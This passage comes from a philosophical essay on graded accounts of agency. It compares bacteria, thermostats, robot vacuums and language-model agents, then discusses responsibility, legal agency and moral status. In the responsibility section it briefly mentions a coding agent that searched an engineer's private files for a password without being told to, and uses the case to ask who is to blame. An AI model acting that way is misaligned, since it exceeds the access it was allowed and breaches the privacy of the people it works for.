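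Most graded accounts also keep a minimum. Dung treats basic goal-directedness as a requirement for the other four dimensions, because a system with no goals has nothing to plan for. A robot that moves entirely at random is therefore not an agent, however much it affects its surroundings. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a higher minimum, requiring an agent to have a lasting intention, perceive its situation, judge what matters in it, select actions within constraints, and use feedback to revise what it does. A system may have some of these only in part, and above the minimum agency comes in degrees. Dung's minimum probably includes the thermostat, but the stricter one arguably excludes it, since the thermostat never uses the feedback it gets from the room to revise its rule.

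### One spectrum for organisms and artefacts

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, place organisms and artefacts on one spectrum but give great weight to where their organisation comes from. They require a system to reduce many small-scale details to a few quantities, and those quantities to constrain the details. *E. coli*, for example, combines the signals from its many receptors into the level of activated CheY, which controls the direction its flagella turn.

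A rolling stone neither compresses information nor has internal states that control what it does. The Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, has such a state: the angle of its spinning arms, which controls a valve. But the governor does not compress information. Language models have both features, since they turn text into compact internal states that affect what they write next.

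Horibe and Suzuki still deny that language models are agents, because developers shaped their organisation to satisfy an outside standard, such as matching the training data. They count bacteria as minimal agents because a bacterium organises itself around keeping its metabolism going. An observer may describe the cell as trying to follow a gradient, but that description can fail when conditions change, because the cell may reorganise itself in a way the description doesn't cover. They place humans, with their long-term commitments and stories about themselves, at the top of the spectrum.

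Part of this argument depends on history, so it has the same difficulty with sheepdogs as other arguments from imposed goals. One of Horibe and Suzuki's examples is also weaker than it looks. *E. coli* reduces the activity of its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of an oxygen shortage. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response. That took generations, so the population adapted, as in Tierra, and no individual cell had to revise its expectations.

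The stronger part is about what the system is doing now. Horibe and Suzuki suggest that engineers who want autonomous machines should look for designs in which a machine must maintain its own organisation to persist.

Chai and Railton draw the line much lower. In their University of Michigan working paper, which they updated in July 2026, they describe agents by how far they have seven capacities:

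- representing their surroundings, their own state and their options
- pursuing goals
- estimating the value of different actions
- choosing between them
- planning and monitoring their own progress
- learning when results differ from what they expected
- doing all this without outside control.

Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva or a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, provided one remembers how limited it is. The larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to attach itself. The vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and switch itself on when the floor is dusty. Both differ from a grain of sand in a current, even if the grain follows the same path. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, but they treat this as a limit on existing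 systems, not as a reason to deny that those systems are agents.

### Choosing and weighing the dimensions

A vacuum cleaner can therefore be an agent on one graded account while a language model that writes software fails to be one on another. Grading alone does not settle the dispute. Neither Chai and Railton's seven capacities nor Dung's five dimensions include self-maintenance. If someone added it to Dung's list as a sixth dimension, the bacterium would score 2 on it and the language-model agent 0. Barandiaran and colleagues would still object, because they think no other score could make up for a 0 on self-maintenance.

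Dung excludes any such requirement because he thinks an account of agency should not specify how a system came about or what it is made of. He also assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceivable. This assumption is reasonable for comparing AI systems, since an account that scored them all zero would be useless for that. But a defender of the biological condition could reply that an account's usefulness for comparing machines is no evidence that machines act. Dung leaves open whether his account describes what agency really is or is only a practical tool.

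Anyone who wants a single ranking also has to decide how much each dimension counts. If all five count equally, and the disputed score for intentionality is 0, the bacterium gets 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4 and the language-model agent gets 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6. If efficacy counts four times as much as each of the others, the bacterium ranks higher, 10 to 9. Nothing about the two systems shows which weights are correct.

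Dung avoids this problem by not adding the scores, so many pairs of systems have no overall ranking. That seems right, since few practical questions require one. For example, to judge whether an AI system could gain dangerous amounts of power, Dung would look mainly at whether it has goals, acts without prompting, affects the world directly and makes long-term plans. It would not matter much whether the system is alive. A biologist studying the origin of life would need to know about self-maintenance and could ignore the ability to reflect on reasons.

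The graded accounts settle some smaller disagreements. People who argue about whether *E. coli* is "really" an agent may agree that it starts its own movements and cannot plan, in which case they disagree only about how to use the word "agent". But the dispute between Dung and the defenders of the biological condition is not just about wording, because the defenders are asking whether a machine's goals belong to the machine, and a score for how well it pursues them does not settle that.

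### Responsibility

A system can act without being responsible for what it does, just as a dog can when it bites a postman. Blame usually requires that the agent could understand why the act was wrong and could have acted on that understanding. Calling a system an agent in the wide sense therefore does not change who is responsible for the damage it causes.

Whether a system meets the up-to-it condition matters more, because the condition concerns how much the designers and users settled in advance. In the case of the coding agent that searched an engineer's files for a password, the engineer would plainly be to blame if they had told it to. If nobody told it to or foresaw that it would, it is harder to blame anyone for that particular search, but the developer may still be at fault for releasing a system that could search private files unasked.

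In some cases nobody may be at fault. Chai and Railton imagine a self-driving car that has passed every safety test and causes an accident while its human co-pilot is taking proper care. They expect producers and users to remain responsible for now, but think this will become harder to justify as systems become more autonomous. They compare AI agents with companies, which can own property, outlive their members, pay fines and go bankrupt. The law regulates companies without assuming that a company has a single mind or moral feelings. It could similarly penalise an AI agent by restricting its freedom or its access to resources, and the agent could learn from the penalty.

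Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) provides terms for this possibility. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. One of these is the individual, non-human legal agent. A legislature could give an AI system this status without deciding whether the system can be morally good or bad. Fourie thinks the distinction is becoming more important because systems that pursue sub-goals make it harder to trace an act to a particular person.

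The comparison with companies shows that legal agency does not require a mind, but not that penalties would work the same way on artificial systems. A fine affects a company because its owners lose money and can replace its managers, whereas a language-model agent normally owns nothing. If a court ordered the agent to stop working, its users would bear the loss, and if developers retrained it, they would be repairing a product. It would also be hard to decide which system to penalise. Chai and Railton point out that the program driving a car may run partly on distant computers, that several agents may contribute to one result, and that developers constantly update or replace them. Legal agency might still help the victim of an accident if the law required someone to insure the system, but the money would then come from people rather than from the agent.

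### Moral status

Someone who is responsible can owe things to others, while moral status is about what others owe to a being for its own sake. Smashing a stranger's vase wrongs the owner but not the vase, because the vase has no moral status. A being can have moral status without being responsible for anything, as a newborn baby does.

On what Dung calls the dominant view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Most critics of this view accept that sentience is enough for moral status but doubt that it is necessary. Some think a certain kind of agency would also be enough, even in a being that felt nothing.

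Dung uses his dimensions to work out what such a view would require. Basic goal-directedness is necessary, because a system that seeks and avoids nothing has no interests based on agency. It is not sufficient, because a system can pursue a goal without the goal mattering to it in any morally relevant way. A system that plans has further interests concerning its future. Death is bad for people partly because it prevents them from finishing what they have begun, so long-term goals might count against destroying such a system. But a distant goal need not matter to the system any more than an immediate one does.

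Intentionality might supply what is missing. If a being can reflect on its interests and decide to endorse them, it has taken an attitude of care towards them, and some philosophers think its interests may then count morally. Dung describes this argument without committing to it.

The reply is that acting need not involve feeling. Dung's five dimensions leave open whether a system experiences anything, so a program could in principle score highly on all of them without having any experiences. If someone deleted such a program halfway through a project, its plans would fail, but it would feel no pain or disappointment. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think existing AI agents have experiences, though they add that very little is known about what produces experience in anything.

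This reply is strong against the simpler forms of goal-pursuit. A chess program that loses its queen has suffered a setback, but that is no reason to feel sorry for it. Even intrinsic goals do not seem to be enough. If the biological condition is correct, sugar really is good for *E. coli* and soap is bad for it, but people do not wrong the bacteria by washing their hands.

The reply is less decisive against reflective endorsement. Imagine a being that feels nothing but has spent years writing a history of its city, has considered giving it up, and has decided it is worth finishing. Some people would think it wrong to burn the manuscript for fun, even if nobody else ever wanted to read it. Others would think that without any feeling there is nobody to wrong. They disagree about what makes a life matter, and a more exact definition of agency would not resolve that.

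It is also hard to tell whether a language model endorses anything. A model can write a thoughtful defence of finishing a project and, if the user asks, an equally thoughtful defence of abandoning it, so neither text is good evidence of endorsement. A preference that persisted across many tasks, and that the model defended when users argued against it, would be stronger evidence. But training could produce that behaviour too, so researchers would also have to examine what was happening inside the model.
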